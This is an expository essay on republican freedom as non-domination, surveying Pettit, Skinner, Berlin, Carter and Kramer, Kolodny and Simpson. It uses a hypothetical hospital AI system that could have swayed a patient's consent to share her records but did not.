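# Freedom as non-domination and the unused power to steer another person's choice

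## What republicans mean by freedom

In political philosophy, republican freedom is the condition of not living under another's power to interfere in your choices. The name refers to the Roman republic and to later writers who drew on Roman ideas, not to modern parties. On this view, a person is unfree if somebody could interfere with her more or less as he pleased, even if nobody does. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner revived the idea in the 1990s, and people who work on it now usually call themselves neo-republicans.

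Suppose a hospital's AI system asks a patient whether she will share her records with a research group. It explains accurately who would see them and why, answers her questions truthfully, and she agrees. The system also had enough information about her, and enough skill with words, to change her mind if she had been inclined to refuse. Because she was willing, it never used that power. Was her choice free, given that the system could have steered it?

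Nobody lied to her or pressed her, and she got what she wanted. For a republican, that isn't enough to show that her choice was free, because the same could be true of someone who lives entirely at another's mercy and happens to want what the other wants.

### Three theories of a free choice

Republicans are concerned with social freedom, as distinct from free will or self-control. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, treats a choice as a set of mutually exclusive options that together cover everything the person could do. He thinks any theory of social freedom should accept that a hindrance can reduce freedom even when it is lawful or morally right, and even when the person welcomes it. So calling the patient unfree would not by itself imply that the hospital had done anything wrong.

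Theories of freedom differ over which hindrances reduce it, and Pettit sorts them by three questions. Must the hindrance come from another agent, or can a natural event such as a flood count? Must it remove an option, or is it enough to make the option more burdensome or misrepresent it? Must it affect the option the person prefers, or does hindering any option count? The possible answers yield eight theories, three of which have had a real presence in the literature.

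| | What takes freedom away | Must it block the option outright? | Must it affect the preferred option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Any external obstacle, natural or human | Yes | Yes |
| Berlin | Interference by another person | No | No |
| Republicans | Another agent's control, used or unused | No | No |

On Pettit's reading, the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that a person lacks freedom only when something outside her prevents her from doing what she has a will to do. A flooded road can make her unfree just as a locked gate can. A penalty doesn't, because she can still act and accept the penalty, and neither does a locked gate she has no wish to open. The patient wanted to say yes and did, so by this standard she was free, and she would have been just as free if the hospital had secretly disabled the "no" button.

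Isaiah Berlin, whose 1958 Oxford lecture set the terms for the later debate, objected that if freedom means getting what you want, a prisoner can free himself by learning to like his cell. Pettit calls the objection devastating, and remarks that Berlin seems not to have noticed that Hobbes held the view he was attacking. Berlin concluded that a choice is free only if every option is open, including those the person will never take. He counted only obstacles that other people put in the way. If someone had disabled one button, the patient would therefore have lost some freedom even though she pressed the other. But nobody disabled it, so on Berlin's theory too she chose freely.

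Pettit adds a doorkeeper to Berlin's image of open doors. Suppose all the doors are open to a woman, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them at his discretion. He lets her through, perhaps because he likes her or because he doesn't mind the door she has chosen. Berlin would have to call her free, but Pettit does not, since she got through only because the doorkeeper allowed it. On Pettit's account, a choice is free only if the doors are open and nobody is in a position to close them. He suspects that Berlin might have been tempted by this view, since Berlin once wrote of needing room in which he was legally accountable to no one for his movements, and a person is accountable even to a doorkeeper who never shuts a door.

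Illness and poverty matter to freedom in Pettit's account, even though republicans hold that only another agent can make a person unfree. Pettit argues that a person must be able to take an option before anyone can ask whether she is free to take it. A patient too ill to read the form is therefore neither free nor unfree in the choice, and a society that cares about freedom has reason to help her become able to make it.

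Pettit ranks the theories by how demanding they make freedom and how much weight it can then carry in judging institutions. This standard favours the republican theory over Berlin's, which asks for less. A reader who wants a modest idea of freedom, one that is easy to recognise and perhaps to measure, will not see this lower demand as a flaw. The doorkeeper vividly illustrates what republicans object to, but their objection still needs an argument.

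### Interference, domination and standby control

Pettit distinguishes three forms of interference, and the hospital could have used any of them on the patient. It could have removed an option by giving her a form with no box for refusing. It could have replaced an option with a worse one by sending anyone who refused to the back of the queue for a scan. Refusing with the wait and refusing without it are different options because the difference matters to her, and Pettit calls the worse version "X-minus". Or the system could have misrepresented an option by telling her that the researchers would not see names when they would. Misrepresentation, for Pettit, includes both deception and manipulation of how a person perceives or understands her situation.

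Offers mostly fall outside the list. If she can turn down a reward for sharing the records, she keeps all her existing options and gains the option of sharing them for the reward. An offer she cannot turn down reduces her freedom in the same way as a penalty, however much she likes it.

These boundaries have moved a little and remain in dispute. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, adds credible threats to do any of the three things, where a threat is feasible. He also notes that Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer count only the removal of an option as interference, while Philippe Van Parijs holds that a person may interfere without knowing it. If only removal counts, the system would not have interfered with the patient however cleverly it had argued, because she could still have refused. On Pettit's definition, the answer depends on whether its means of turning a no into a yes would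 have amounted to manipulation. Steering, in the wide sense of changing which option a person chooses, also includes honest argument.

One agent dominates another in a choice when he has an uncontrolled power to interfere in that choice, whether or not he ever uses the power. Older writers called such power "arbitrary", which suggests a power to do unreasonable things. Pettit uses the word descriptively, for a power that its holder can use more or less at will, with little difficulty or danger to himself. A power can be arbitrary in this sense even if its holder is wise and kind and uses it only for good ends. Republicans disagree about what it takes to bring such a power under control.

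Pettit distinguishes active control from standby control. A controller has active control if he hinders an option in advance, or would hinder it if the person chose it. He has standby control if he does neither but could step in if he wanted to. Suppose the hospital had set its system to interfere with every patient who leaned towards no. By Pettit's definition, that would be active control over this patient too, even though she said yes at once and the system never interfered with her. In the original case, the system merely could have interfered, so if she was under control at all, it was standby control.

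A person can be dominated without knowing it. According to Pettit, someone who learns only afterwards that another person had dominating power over her learns that she was less free than she thought. But the holder of the power must have some awareness of it. An agent who has no idea that he has the means to interfere is not, strictly speaking, able to interfere, and so does not dominate. Husbands and employers easily meet this condition, but it is harder to apply to a hospital and its software.

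Domination also comes in degrees. Pettit lists several ways it can vary, including how readily the holder of the power would interfere, how severe the interference could be, and how many obstacles he would face. It also matters whether his advantage comes from momentary luck, like a mugger's, or from a lasting imbalance, like a firm's over a worker with no other prospects. These differences can't simply be added up to show how free someone is. Pettit grants that Hobbes's theory is far easier to apply, and thinks this may be what draws Carter and Kramer to the view that only prevention counts.

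### The kindly master

The standard example of unused power is that of a kind master who never strikes his slave and lets him come and go as he likes. Pettit says the Romans took it for granted that such a slave was unfree simply because he lived under *dominatio*, the relation between a slave and his *dominus*, or master. Everything the slave does depends on his master allowing it.

One Roman source is a speech of February 43 BC (*Philippics* 8.12), in which Cicero argued for war against Mark Antony and accused the senator Calenus of confusing peace with slavery. Cicero said that even if a master is not tyrannical, it is a most wretched thing that he could be (*posse*) if he chose. Cicero was warning free and powerful men that life under Antony would put them in a similar position, not pleading for the people enslaved in Roman households. To make his listeners feel this, he needed only to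 mention the master's power, without any example of its abuse.

Pettit's modern examples are a husband to whom law or culture gives powers over his wife that she lacks over him, and an employer who may dismiss workers at will. Even if the husband is indulgent and wishes he did not have the power, his wife still depends on his continued goodwill. The employer may let his staff speak for or against the government at election time. Pettit calls this latitude of speech, whereas liberty of speech would mean that they did not need his indulgence.

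Skinner contributed to the revival by arguing that this way of thinking has a long history and once prevailed. Hannah Dawson and Annelien de Dijn recount in *Rethinking Liberty before Liberalism* that Berlin had offered two concepts of liberty, a negative one (being left alone) and a positive one (realising one's true or best self). In *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998), Skinner identified a third, which he called neo-Roman. It is also negative, since it defines liberty as the absence of something and prescribes no goal in life, but what must be absent is dependence on another's will.

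Skinner outlines the Roman evidence in a short piece reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. The *Digest*, a compilation of Roman law, begins its treatment of persons by dividing them into free people and slaves. A slave is *in potestate*, in someone's power, while a free person is *sui iuris*, able to act in his own right. Skinner also draws on the historians Sallust, Livy and Tacitus for the idea that anyone who depends on the mere goodwill of another lives in servitude, however high his rank. Tacitus could thus describe the whole senatorial class as living in servitude under the emperor Tiberius.

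One Roman text fits this less well. Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century law textbook, defines freedom in *Book I. Of Persons* as the natural power of doing what we please unless force or law prevents us. Read by itself, that definition is close to Berlin's. Skinner's case rests on the division between free people and slaves that comes just before it, and on the account of slavery that follows, in which one man becomes the property of another, a status that does not depend on how the owner behaves. The text can support either side, and other historians have also raised doubts. Dawson and de Dijn report that Blair Worden questioned whether the tradition had Roman roots at all. Republicans could still be right about freedom even if the Romans had no single view of it.

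In his later book *Liberty as Independence* (2025), Skinner examines how this idea of freedom lost its place. Before the last decades of the eighteenth century, he argues, English-speaking writers widely agreed that to be free was not to be subject to arbitrary power. By the early nineteenth century, most of them took freedom to mean the absence of restraint. Skinner attributes the change to politics rather than, as others have, to the rise of commerce. The American and French revolutions had both appealed to liberty as independence, and British conservatives, alarmed at the prospect of democracy, wanted a definition that could not be used in the same way. He also departs from Pettit's vocabulary, noting that the writers he studies rarely spoke of non-domination and that few of them called themselves republicans.

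Most neo-Roman writers applied their idea of freedom inconsistently. Dawson and de Dijn observe that they condemned their own slavery while endorsing the ownership of slaves, and that they seldom thought women or the poor capable of freedom. The idea was still useful to people they had left out. Mary Wollstonecraft used it to argue for the equality of women, and Frederick Douglass drew on republican thought when he wrote about racial oppression.

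### Free choices and free persons

Skinner holds that before asking whether a particular choice is free, we should ask whether the person choosing is a free person, meaning someone not subject to anyone else's arbitrary power. He notes that he has changed his mind on this since 1998, with help from Pettit's work. On this view, a free person can face restrictions and remain free, as a citizen does when the law forbids a particular act. Someone who is not a free person never chooses freely, however little others interfere with her, because everything she does results partly from someone else's permission, spoken or silent.

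Pettit also gives priority to the free person, but he defines her in terms of choices. For him, being a free person is a status that consists in having an adequate range of choices, equal to that of others, and adequate and equal protection against domination when making them. He does not simply total up a person's undominated choices, because totals would differ from one person to the next, and free people were traditionally thought to be equally free.

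Pettit uses the "eyeball test" to judge whether people are adequately protected. People are free when they can look one another in the eye, with no good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test concerns reasons rather than feelings, so someone at another's mercy fails it even if she is defiant, and a timid person passes if she is well protected. It also allows considerable inequality. Everyone may be equally free to travel, for example, even if only some can afford a chauffeur.

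The choices that need protecting are the basic liberties, meaning the choices that matter for living well in a given society. Pettit's examples include speech, association, religion, movement, changing one's job, and owning and trading property under accepted rules. For Pettit, a basic liberty must be one that everyone can exercise at the same time, which rules out a liberty to take whatever one likes. It must also keep its appeal when many people exercise it, which rules out a liberty to address a meeting whenever one wishes, since nobody would enjoy speaking if everybody spoke at once. The list needs to include only general liberties, because someone who is free to communicate her thoughts is thereby free, within limits, to communicate particular thoughts. Laws and norms have to fix the details, and the list will change with culture and technology, so a list made for ancient Romans would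 not suit modern citizens.

Pettit also holds that domination becomes plainly objectionable when it extends to the basic liberties. Domination in any choice may always be bad to some extent, but domination in the basic liberties is domination of the person.

The kindly master is an imperfect model for the patient's case, because she is nobody's slave and any power the system had over her concerned one decision. But managing one's own affairs is the first example of a basic liberty that Pettit gives in 2026, and it naturally includes deciding who may read one's medical history. If a hospital could interfere at will whenever any patient leaned towards refusing, its advantage would extend beyond one patient and one occasion. Pettit does allow that some powers are too slight to need guarding against because the penalties they could impose are trivial, so a republican who says the patient was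 unfree will have to show that the system's power was not one of these.

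## The argument that an unused power takes away freedom

The examples of the doorkeeper and the kindly master will not persuade a reader who thinks the kindly master's slave is free to do whatever his master allows. Pettit wrote an argument for such a reader in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (*Ethics*, 2011). He starts from Berlin's point about the contented prisoner and tries to show that anyone who accepts it must also accept that an unused power takes away freedom.

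### Liking the cell and charming the doorkeeper

Berlin's reasoning against Hobbes, often called the adaptation argument, concerns a choice between two options, A and B.

1. Suppose a person is free in the choice as long as nobody hinders the option she prefers.
2. She prefers A, and somebody has blocked A, so she is unfree.
3. She teaches herself to prefer B, which is open. By the supposition, she is now free.
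4. So she has made herself free without moving the obstacle.
5. That is absurd, so the supposition is false. She is free only if both A and B are open.

Not everyone finds step 4 absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains that a defender of positive liberty may accept that people become freer by desiring less, which is the path that ascetics, Stoics and Buddhist sages have taken. Berlin compared this to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off. His followers add that people often give up a desire only because others have denied them its object, and that brainwashing can remove desires too. Pettit's argument relies on Berlin's premise, so it gives no reason to change their mind to someone who accepts this kind of liberation.

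The ingratiation argument copies the same steps and puts Berlin's theory in the place of Hobbes's.

1. Suppose a person is free in the choice as long as nobody hinders either option, whichever she prefers.
2. A doorkeeper dislikes her and would shut one of the doors, so she is unfree.
3. She flatters him until he is content to leave both doors open. By the supposition, she is now free.
4. So she has made herself free without reducing his power to shut the doors.
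5. That is absurd, so the supposition is false. She is free only if neither option depends on the doorkeeper's will.

Pettit thinks that Berlin can't use the adaptation argument and reject the ingratiation argument, because in both the person only accommodates herself to a constraint that is still there. But the contented prisoner has changed only his own wishes and still can't leave his cell, whereas the woman who has charmed the doorkeeper can walk through either door, because his ill will was the only obstacle and her flattery removed it. Berlin could therefore accept step 4 of the ingratiation argument and deny that it is absurd, since nobody denies that a prisoner can become free by charming the governor into pardoning him.

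Pettit can correctly answer that a pardon ends the governor's power, while a doorkeeper who leaves a door unlocked as a favour keeps his, which is why step 4 mentions the doorkeeper's power. But if a guard has left a prisoner's door unlocked as a favour and may lock it tomorrow, Berlin would say that the prisoner is free to leave tonight. A republican has to say that he isn't free even tonight, which is the claim the argument was supposed to establish.

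Pettit's argument against Berlin depends largely on why the contented prisoner hasn't freed himself by coming to like his cell. Berlin could say that the door is still shut. Pettit says that nobody becomes free by adapting to whoever constrains her. Both explanations fit the prisoner, but only Pettit's also covers someone who wins over a doorkeeper. A man trapped in a cave by a rockfall doesn't become free by coming to like it either, and since he has nobody to please there, being shut in must be at least part of the explanation. Pettit's argument therefore doesn't force Berlin to give way, but it leaves him in an awkward position, because he has to reject one way of adjusting to a powerful person as a route to freedom and accept another.

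The patient happened to want what the hospital wanted, without changing her wishes or flattering anyone. If Pettit is right about ingratiation, his conclusion also applies to her, because goodwill a person has by luck is no more secure than goodwill she has earned. But if the ingratiation argument fails, her luck gives no independent reason to call her unfree.

### What probability can explain

Berlin's account leaves some room for a reply. Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, a Cambridge lecture, quotes him as saying that negative freedom depends on which doors are open, how many, and "how open they are". By that measure, a door that a moody doorkeeper may shut is perhaps less open than one with no keeper.

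Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer worked out a reply along these lines, most directly in two chapters of the 2008 collection *Republicanism and Political Theory*. They agree with Pettit that the kindly master's slave lacks freedom, but deny that anyone needs a new definition of freedom to say so. *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* (Carter and Shnayderman 2018) describes the two devices the reply relies on.

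An account of freedom as non-interference can register an unused power in two ways. The first is to count the combinations of things a person can do, as well as each thing singly. This draws on an image from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who compared a person's liberties to railway lines on which each turn opens some routes and closes others. A slave who avoids interference by never displeasing his master can do many things, but he can't do them and also displease his master. The second is to weigh each possible interference by how likely it would be if the person attempted the action, whether or not she does. A 50% chance that someone would stop her from leaving counts against her freedom to leave even if she stays at home.

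Some invented numbers show how this works. One master would block any given thing his slave attempts with a probability of 0.01, and another with a probability of 0.5. A free woman in the same town runs a risk of 0.001 from thieves and bullies. If each attempt is independent of the others, these are their chances of doing several things without being stopped:

| | Risk at each attempt | Ten things unhindered | A hundred things unhindered |
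|---|---|---|---|
| Free woman | 0.001 | 99% | 90% |
| Slave of the kinder master | 0.01 | 90% | 37% |
| Slave of the harsher master | 0.5 | 0.1% | Practically nil |

This measure is cruder than those Carter and Kramer propose, but it ranks the three people in the order a republican would expect. It also shows how a small risk adds up over a life. On any one attempt, the slave of the kinder master seems almost as free as the free woman, but he is far less likely than she is to succeed in all of a hundred attempts.

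The liberal can use the same numbers against the ingratiation argument. Suppose a single master blocks his slave with a probability of 0.01 while she flatters him and 0.5 when she doesn't. She has a 99% chance of being able to visit her sister if she flatters him, but only a 50% chance if she first tells him what she thinks of him. Step 3 of the ingratiation argument therefore fails, because flattery doesn't make her fully free even by the liberal's standard if she has only a 50% chance of being able to carry out some combinations of actions.

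In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, his chapter in the 2008 collection, Carter concludes that liberals and republicans who define freedom differently will still give very similar answers about who is freer than whom, or whether someone has lost freedom. He calls this the "equivalent-judgements thesis". He notes that the two definitions might refer to the same thing or to different things that usually occur together, and that the thesis alone gives no reason to prefer either definition. Kramer's contribution explains why the two things would occur together. Anyone who wants to make the oppressive use of power unlikely will typically do best to prevent people from accumulating that power.

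Pettit and Skinner replied that the possibility of interference is enough to make a person unfree, however improbable it is. If the kinder master's probability of interfering were lowered to 0.0001, his slave would run a smaller risk than the free woman does from thieves and bullies. The probability measure would then count him as freer than she is, which no republican could accept. Carter and Shnayderman report the liberal answer that such a master is highly unrealistic, and that if he did exist, his slave would have no precariousness or constant fear to complain of, and so no claim to be unfree.

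The point about realism is plausible for human masters, whose moods change and whose heirs may be worse, but less plausible for the hospital. Suppose the system's means of changing a patient's mind would count as interference if used. The hospital might keep those means in place but set the system so that it almost never used them on a reluctant patient. The hospital would then have the power to interfere but be very unlikely to use it, a combination Carter and Kramer think is rare, and the liberal would have to call the patient almost perfectly free to refuse.

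Republicans also face an objection from the opposite direction. If what matters is the power, a slave whose master has a 0.01 probability of interfering looks as unfree as one whose master has a 0.5 probability. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* objects that, on the republican view, domination alone damages freedom as much as domination with interference, and adds that Pettit and Skinner find this implausible. Pettit can reply that domination comes in degrees, which depend partly on how ready the master is to interfere. This is a fair answer, but it brings likelihood into the republican's own measure and so moves his view closer to Carter's.

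Moen's doctoral dissertation, *The Republican Dilemma* (2020), on which Pettit commented in draft, is the fullest assessment of Carter's thesis. Moen finds that the thesis holds against Pettit's theory, because a state that gives its citizens the protection Pettit asks for also promotes freedom as Carter and Kramer define it. In Moen's view, republicans can avoid this result only if they stop counting interference that makes citizens committed to protecting one another as a loss of freedom, and then demand stronger protection for the freedom that remains. But the state would then have to shape what people want more than a society with many ways of life can allow. Moen thinks republicans must therefore either support the same policies as liberals or defend an ideal that few modern citizens would welcome, though they could still use that ideal to criticise political apathy.

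Moen's verdict concerns how much freedom people have and how a state should promote it. A person can accept it and still think that the slave of the kinder master has a complaint that no percentage can express. In *Domination and Freedom*, Boccacci (2023) offers one account of this complaint, on which domination lowers the value of a person's freedom but not its amount.

### Whether the kindly master interferes after all

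Some liberals include probability in the definition of freedom. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson begin *Freedom from Fear* (2007) with a couple who would like to paint their house white in a city that forbids it, and ask when the ban takes away their freedom. The couple must lose it before a constable comes to the door, since they had something to fear long before then. But if the bare possibility of a constable were enough, people would take fright too early, because the chance may be tiny. Goodin and Jackson conclude that freedom is the absence of *probable* external impediments, as opposed to actual or possible ones. On their view, a power that its holder is very unlikely to use doesn't make anyone unfree.

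Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, rejects the choice between actual, probable and possible interference. He thinks Goodin and Jackson assume without argument that the city interferes only when the constable knocks. In his view, Carter and Kramer made a similar mistake when they conceded to Pettit that a slave could escape actual interference altogether.

Goldwater's first example is a prisoner who sits still. If the walls interfered with him only when he pushed against them, he could free himself by not moving, which is absurd. So the walls interfere with him throughout his sentence. A law works in the same way, since otherwise a citizen would be free to do anything illegal as long as she never did it. Someone might object that an untouched wall only *would* stop the prisoner if he pushed. Goldwater replies that this is true because of what the wall actually is, much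 as glass is fragile before it breaks. He says prison walls are an actual interference with a possible choice, not a possible interference with an actual choice. An unenforced law, like a wall with loose bars, may fail to confine anyone.

He then asks what a master who never interferes would have to be like. Suppose his slave wants to take a job elsewhere, denounce slavery in public or stop the sale of his children. If the master allows all this, the man is no longer his slave, and if the master forbids any of it, he interferes. The only other possibility is that the slave doesn't want these things, but then the example becomes that of the contented slave, and everyone in this debate agrees that contentment doesn't make a slave free. Besides, slavery is a legal institution, and the law restricts the slave whatever his owner permits, just as a Mafia boss's permission doesn't make anyone free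 to murder.

Goldwater says the same about one of Pettit's favourite examples. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald indulges his wife Nora in everything, and Pettit says she has all the latitude that a woman of her time could have wished for. But the law puts a wife under her husband's authority, and Nora can't do what it forbids. Goldwater counts this as interference, and domination as an especially intense form of it. Unlike Carter and Kramer, he can therefore say that a slave is necessarily unfree, and not merely because interference is likely.

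This argument is strong for slavery and marriage, where the law backs the powerful person, but weaker for a doorkeeper with no law behind him. Goldwater suggests that being subject to another's will is itself a lasting state of interference. Yet he also says that if guards surrounded a prisoner and chose to let him go, this would be like a cell whose walls don't hold, and the prisoner would not be unfree. A doorkeeper who is happy for everyone to pass is much like those guards. Unlike a wall, which stops anyone who pushes against it, he is able to stop people but has no tendency to do so.

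If the hospital had set its system to interfere with anyone who leaned towards refusing, Goldwater could say that the hospital was interfering with the patient from the start of the conversation. To say the same of the original case, he would have to count the mere ability to interfere as interference, and his disagreement with Pettit would then be mostly about what the word "interference" means.

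### Power or rank

Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), agrees that republicans have noticed something wrong in slavery and caste but thinks they have misdescribed it. He thinks the wrong is subordination, being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and that people have a claim not to stand in such a relation of inferiority. He traces their dislike of it to the pecking orders of other social animals, which symbols and self-consciousness have since transformed. Pettit describes Kolodny's position and responds to it in a 2026 paper.

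Three kinds of inequality can make a person subordinate. Somebody may have power over her, or may have more power over third parties than she has. Or others may, for no good reason, give her less regard than they give him, so that she has less claim on their courtesy and their willingness to serve her interests. These inequalities amount to subordination only when the people involved register them. The stronger party may use his power or welcome the inequality, or the weaker may submit by showing fear, or even gratitude that he has held back. An inequality may also be less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if, for instance, it is brief, confined to one setting or easy to escape, or if the two people are equals in some deeper way.

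In Kolodny's sense, subordination requires a real relationship between individual human beings. He thinks it is a category mistake to rank a person below a collective body, so neither a company nor a state can be anyone's superior. The patient would therefore have no complaint of this kind against the hospital as a body or against its software. She didn't know about the power and submitted to nobody, and the encounter was a single conversation. If somebody subordinated her, it must have been a person behind the system, and nothing in the case suggests there was one.

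Pettit's paper also points out an awkward consequence of making subordination depend on how the parties register the inequality. A master could then end it by declining to use or endorse his power to interfere, and a slave could help to end it by refusing to submit, though neither would end domination. Berlin's adaptation argument threatens any theory of freedom on which a person can become free by changing her attitude, and Kolodny comes close to allowing something similar for subordination. He can reply that a slave who refuses to bow changes his relations with his master and not just his feelings, but the master can still sell him.

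Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "mastery" and "servitude." Kolodny says the words have always referred to one person ranking below another, not merely being exposed to another's will. Pettit thinks this is wrong as both etymology and usage, because a master is someone who has power over others, and a person in servitude is at the mercy of that power. In his view, low rank usually follows once everybody knows about the power. He is willing to say that the two theories identify two real evils. He also argues, following the philosopher Jake Zuehl, that slavery and caste are wrong in too many ways to show which theory is right.

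Kolodny's more serious charge is that republicans worry about things that never happen. The slave's complaint against a kindly master would come down to the existence of "some counterfactual world" in which the master treats him badly, whereas subordination takes place in the actual one. Pettit answers by separating two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* someone to interfere with her, because he has the power to do it now. Or it may merely be possible *that* someone will one day acquire such a power. (Kolodny also argues that republicans must find domination everywhere, and Pettit relies on the same distinction to deny it.)

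The slave whose master interferes with a probability of 0.01 faces the same risk as a citizen who has a 0.01 chance of interference from a gang that has not yet formed. In Pettit's terms, they have the same probability-based reason for concern, which would grow or shrink with the risk. Only the slave also has a power-based reason, because a particular man already has him in his power. Pettit holds that this reason remains however unlikely the master is to act. It also concerns the actual world, because the master has this power today whether or not he uses it.

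This answers the charge that domination is merely hypothetical, but it doesn't yet show that power matters apart from the probability of interference, which Carter and Kramer deny. Pettit's own eyeball test makes this harder to show, because it depends on whether people have good reason for fear or deference. If a master would almost certainly leave his slave alone whatever she did, even if she was rude to him, it is hard to see what reason she has to defer. Pettit's best answer is probably that the master controls how likely he is to interfere. He can raise that probability whenever he likes and she has no say, so even her reasons for feeling safe depend on him. The patient is in the same position if the hospital alone decides how its system will treat a refusal.

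## Actual power and merely possible power

If an unused power takes away freedom however unlikely its holder is to use it, it matters what counts as having a power. Almost any small group could stop almost anyone from doing almost anything by acting together. Keith Dowding called this the coalition problem in 2011. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that if the mere possibility of such a coalition is domination, everyone is always dominated, and it makes no sense to treat that as an injustice. Republicans hold that other people's goodwill doesn't make a person free. But goodwill, or lack of interest, seems to be all that keeps the strangers in a busy square from combining against a woman crossing it, and nobody thinks she is in the position of a slave.

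Pettit and Christian List replied that a collection of people can't dominate anyone unless its members have organised themselves to form shared aims and act on them as a single agent, as a company or a state does. The students in a lecture hall could drive out the professor if they all chose to, but they haven't organised themselves to do so. The political philosopher Thomas Simpson then pointed out that this reply isn't enough for republicans, because their own theory relies on an unorganised crowd.

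### Simpson's dilemma

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, builds his argument on two cases. In each, a slave has three masters, and no master is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two could do it together. In *Nearly Coordinated Masters*, one master is ready to interfere, and the other two are benevolent and refuse to join her. The slave is at the mercy of each benevolent master, since if either changed her mind, she and the first master would interfere. In *Non-Coordinating Masters*, all three are benevolent. Simpson argues that a republican who finds domination in the first case must also find it in the second. In both cases the slave would be wise to ingratiate himself with his masters, and Pettit argued against Berlin that nobody becomes free by ingratiation.

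Simpson gives the cases a real setting, in which a Dalit, a man from a caste once called untouchable, draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off a single attacker. If an angry Brahmin is looking for help to attack him, the Dalit's safety plainly depends on what the bystanders decide. Now suppose every villager has come to reject caste, and he fills his bucket without worrying about his safety. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and republicans say that the good convictions of the powerful don't make anyone else free.

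The full argument runs as follows.

1. A person is free only if nobody can interfere with her at will, and a check on that power has to come from outside its holder. The holder's own kindness or conscience isn't enough.
2. People need a state to protect them from one another, and a state strong enough to do that can also interfere with any of them.
3. So people are free only if something outside the state controls it. Ultimately that must be the people, who would resist a state that ignored them.
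4. The people are not an organised agent. They have this power only in the sense that enough of them could act together.
5. If being able to act together is enough for the people to have a power over the state, it is also enough for any other set of people to have a power over any individual.
6. Only self-restraint keeps such sets of people from using that power, and by step 1 self-restraint doesn't count.
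7. So either the people have no power over the state, and the state dominates everyone, or they have it, and other people dominate everyone.

A republican could try to block step 5 by insisting that only a single will can dominate. Simpson considers a test for this, taken from Kolodny, on which an agent has the power to interfere if the interference would happen were she to decide on it while everyone else's decisions stayed fixed. In *Nearly Coordinated Masters*, either benevolent master passes the test, because the hostile master is already waiting for her. In *Non-Coordinating Masters*, nobody does. But by the same test, nobody has the power to overthrow a government, and nobody on a beach has the power to save a drowning swimmer by forming a human chain, though the people there can plainly save him. Simpson therefore adds a test for groups, on which a group has the power to interfere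 if the interference would happen were all its members to decide on it together while everyone outside the group stayed as they are. The three benevolent masters pass this test, and so does almost any crowd.

Simpson also denies that this domination might be mild. On his reading of Pettit, the low likelihood of an attack can't make it less serious, though Pettit's more recent list of the ways domination varies includes how ready the holder is to interfere. Simpson thinks that readers in rich, stable countries underestimate how easily crowds form. He wrote the paper in Ahmedabad, a city marked by riots against Muslims years earlier. He concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue, and that republicans should stop demanding that every check come from outside.

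### When a crowd has a power

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept all of this except step 5. They agree that if every possible team had the powers Simpson ascribes to it, domination would be inescapable and no amount of self-restraint would remove it.

Lovett and Pettit's main example is a woman who runs the same route through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her together, though none could do it alone. Suppose that two of them would each like to attack her with the other's help. Lovett and Pettit say that the pair still lacks the power to attack her unless two further conditions hold. Each must know that the other wants to do it, and know that the other knows. There must also be a plan that both can see, such as a time and a place to meet. In a healthy society, neither would dare sound out the other, since proposing an assault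 to a neighbour would probably leave them isolated. The runner therefore has no reason to flatter every pair of residents.

Lovett and Pettit call a group a capable team when both conditions already hold, so that its members would need only the shared wish to interfere. A capable team can dominate without ever acting. Lovett and Pettit imagine a Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells him to leave, the others won't object, and will help throw him out if he refuses. They dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee in peace. In an ordinary café today, the customers could in some sense gang up on a stranger, but none of them could expect the others' support.

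The same reasoning explains how the people can control a government without dominating one another. Citizens are a team capable of resisting the government when protesters against an abuse of power can expect others to back them and civic groups are ready to organise. But someone who tried to raise a mob against a random neighbour would be condemned. Lovett and Pettit admit that citizens may not be capable of resistance in a democracy where officials intimidate them or few people care.

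Simpson's examples fit this reply quite well. Everyone on the beach can see the swimmer, can see that others see him, and can work out how to form a chain. Simpson's other example of a joint power is a nuclear launch in which three officials must turn their keys at the same moment, and they have a procedure for doing it. These cases show that people can hold a power together without being an organised agent, but not that every collection of people holds one.

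The reply works less well for the three masters. Lovett and Pettit say that if the masters haven't yet come to an understanding, they don't dominate the slave, but that it might be so easy for them to reach one that he has good reason to fear and defer to them anyway. They attribute his fear to the *probability* that a power will form, not to an existing power. On this account, the eyeball test applies only once it is settled that somebody has a power, much as fading spots show that a child is over the measles only if measles caused the spots. This is consistent, but it means that a slave may have to watch his step just as carefully when nobody dominates him, which makes the difference between having a power and being one conversation away from it a weak basis for deciding whether he is free.

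Simpson may also keep part of his conclusion. The man at the well is protected because a villager who called for an attack would now meet disgust. The others' disgust is an external check on each villager, but it comes from what the villagers believe. Lovett and Pettit can say that the village as a whole has no will and so needs no check, but the protection still depends on a good many people continuing to hold decent views. Simpson published a rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust* (2019), in the same journal.

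### Possible for someone and possible that someone

Pettit returned to the problem in 2026 because Kolodny had made a similar charge. Kolodny asks whether you would suffer interference if every other will, individual or collective, turned against you. He thinks you plausibly would, and that republicans must therefore find domination everywhere.

Pettit answers by distinguishing interference that is possible *for* an existing agent from the mere possibility *that* such an agent will come to exist. The strangers in the square might form a gang, but no gang now exists that could decide whether to let the woman pass, so nobody has power over her. Pettit uses the same distinction to defend the slave's complaint against a kindly master.

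On this account, agents other than formal organisations can also dominate. In 2019 Pettit reserved the term "enduring will" for agents that can respond to an open-ended range of situations. He now distinguishes a collective that makes its own plans, such as a local council, from one with only a few ready-made plans, such as a team of lifeguards. The lifeguards would dominate the bathers if they could decide as they pleased who was fit to swim. A hospital makes its own plans, as a council does, so as a body it can be an agent of the required kind.

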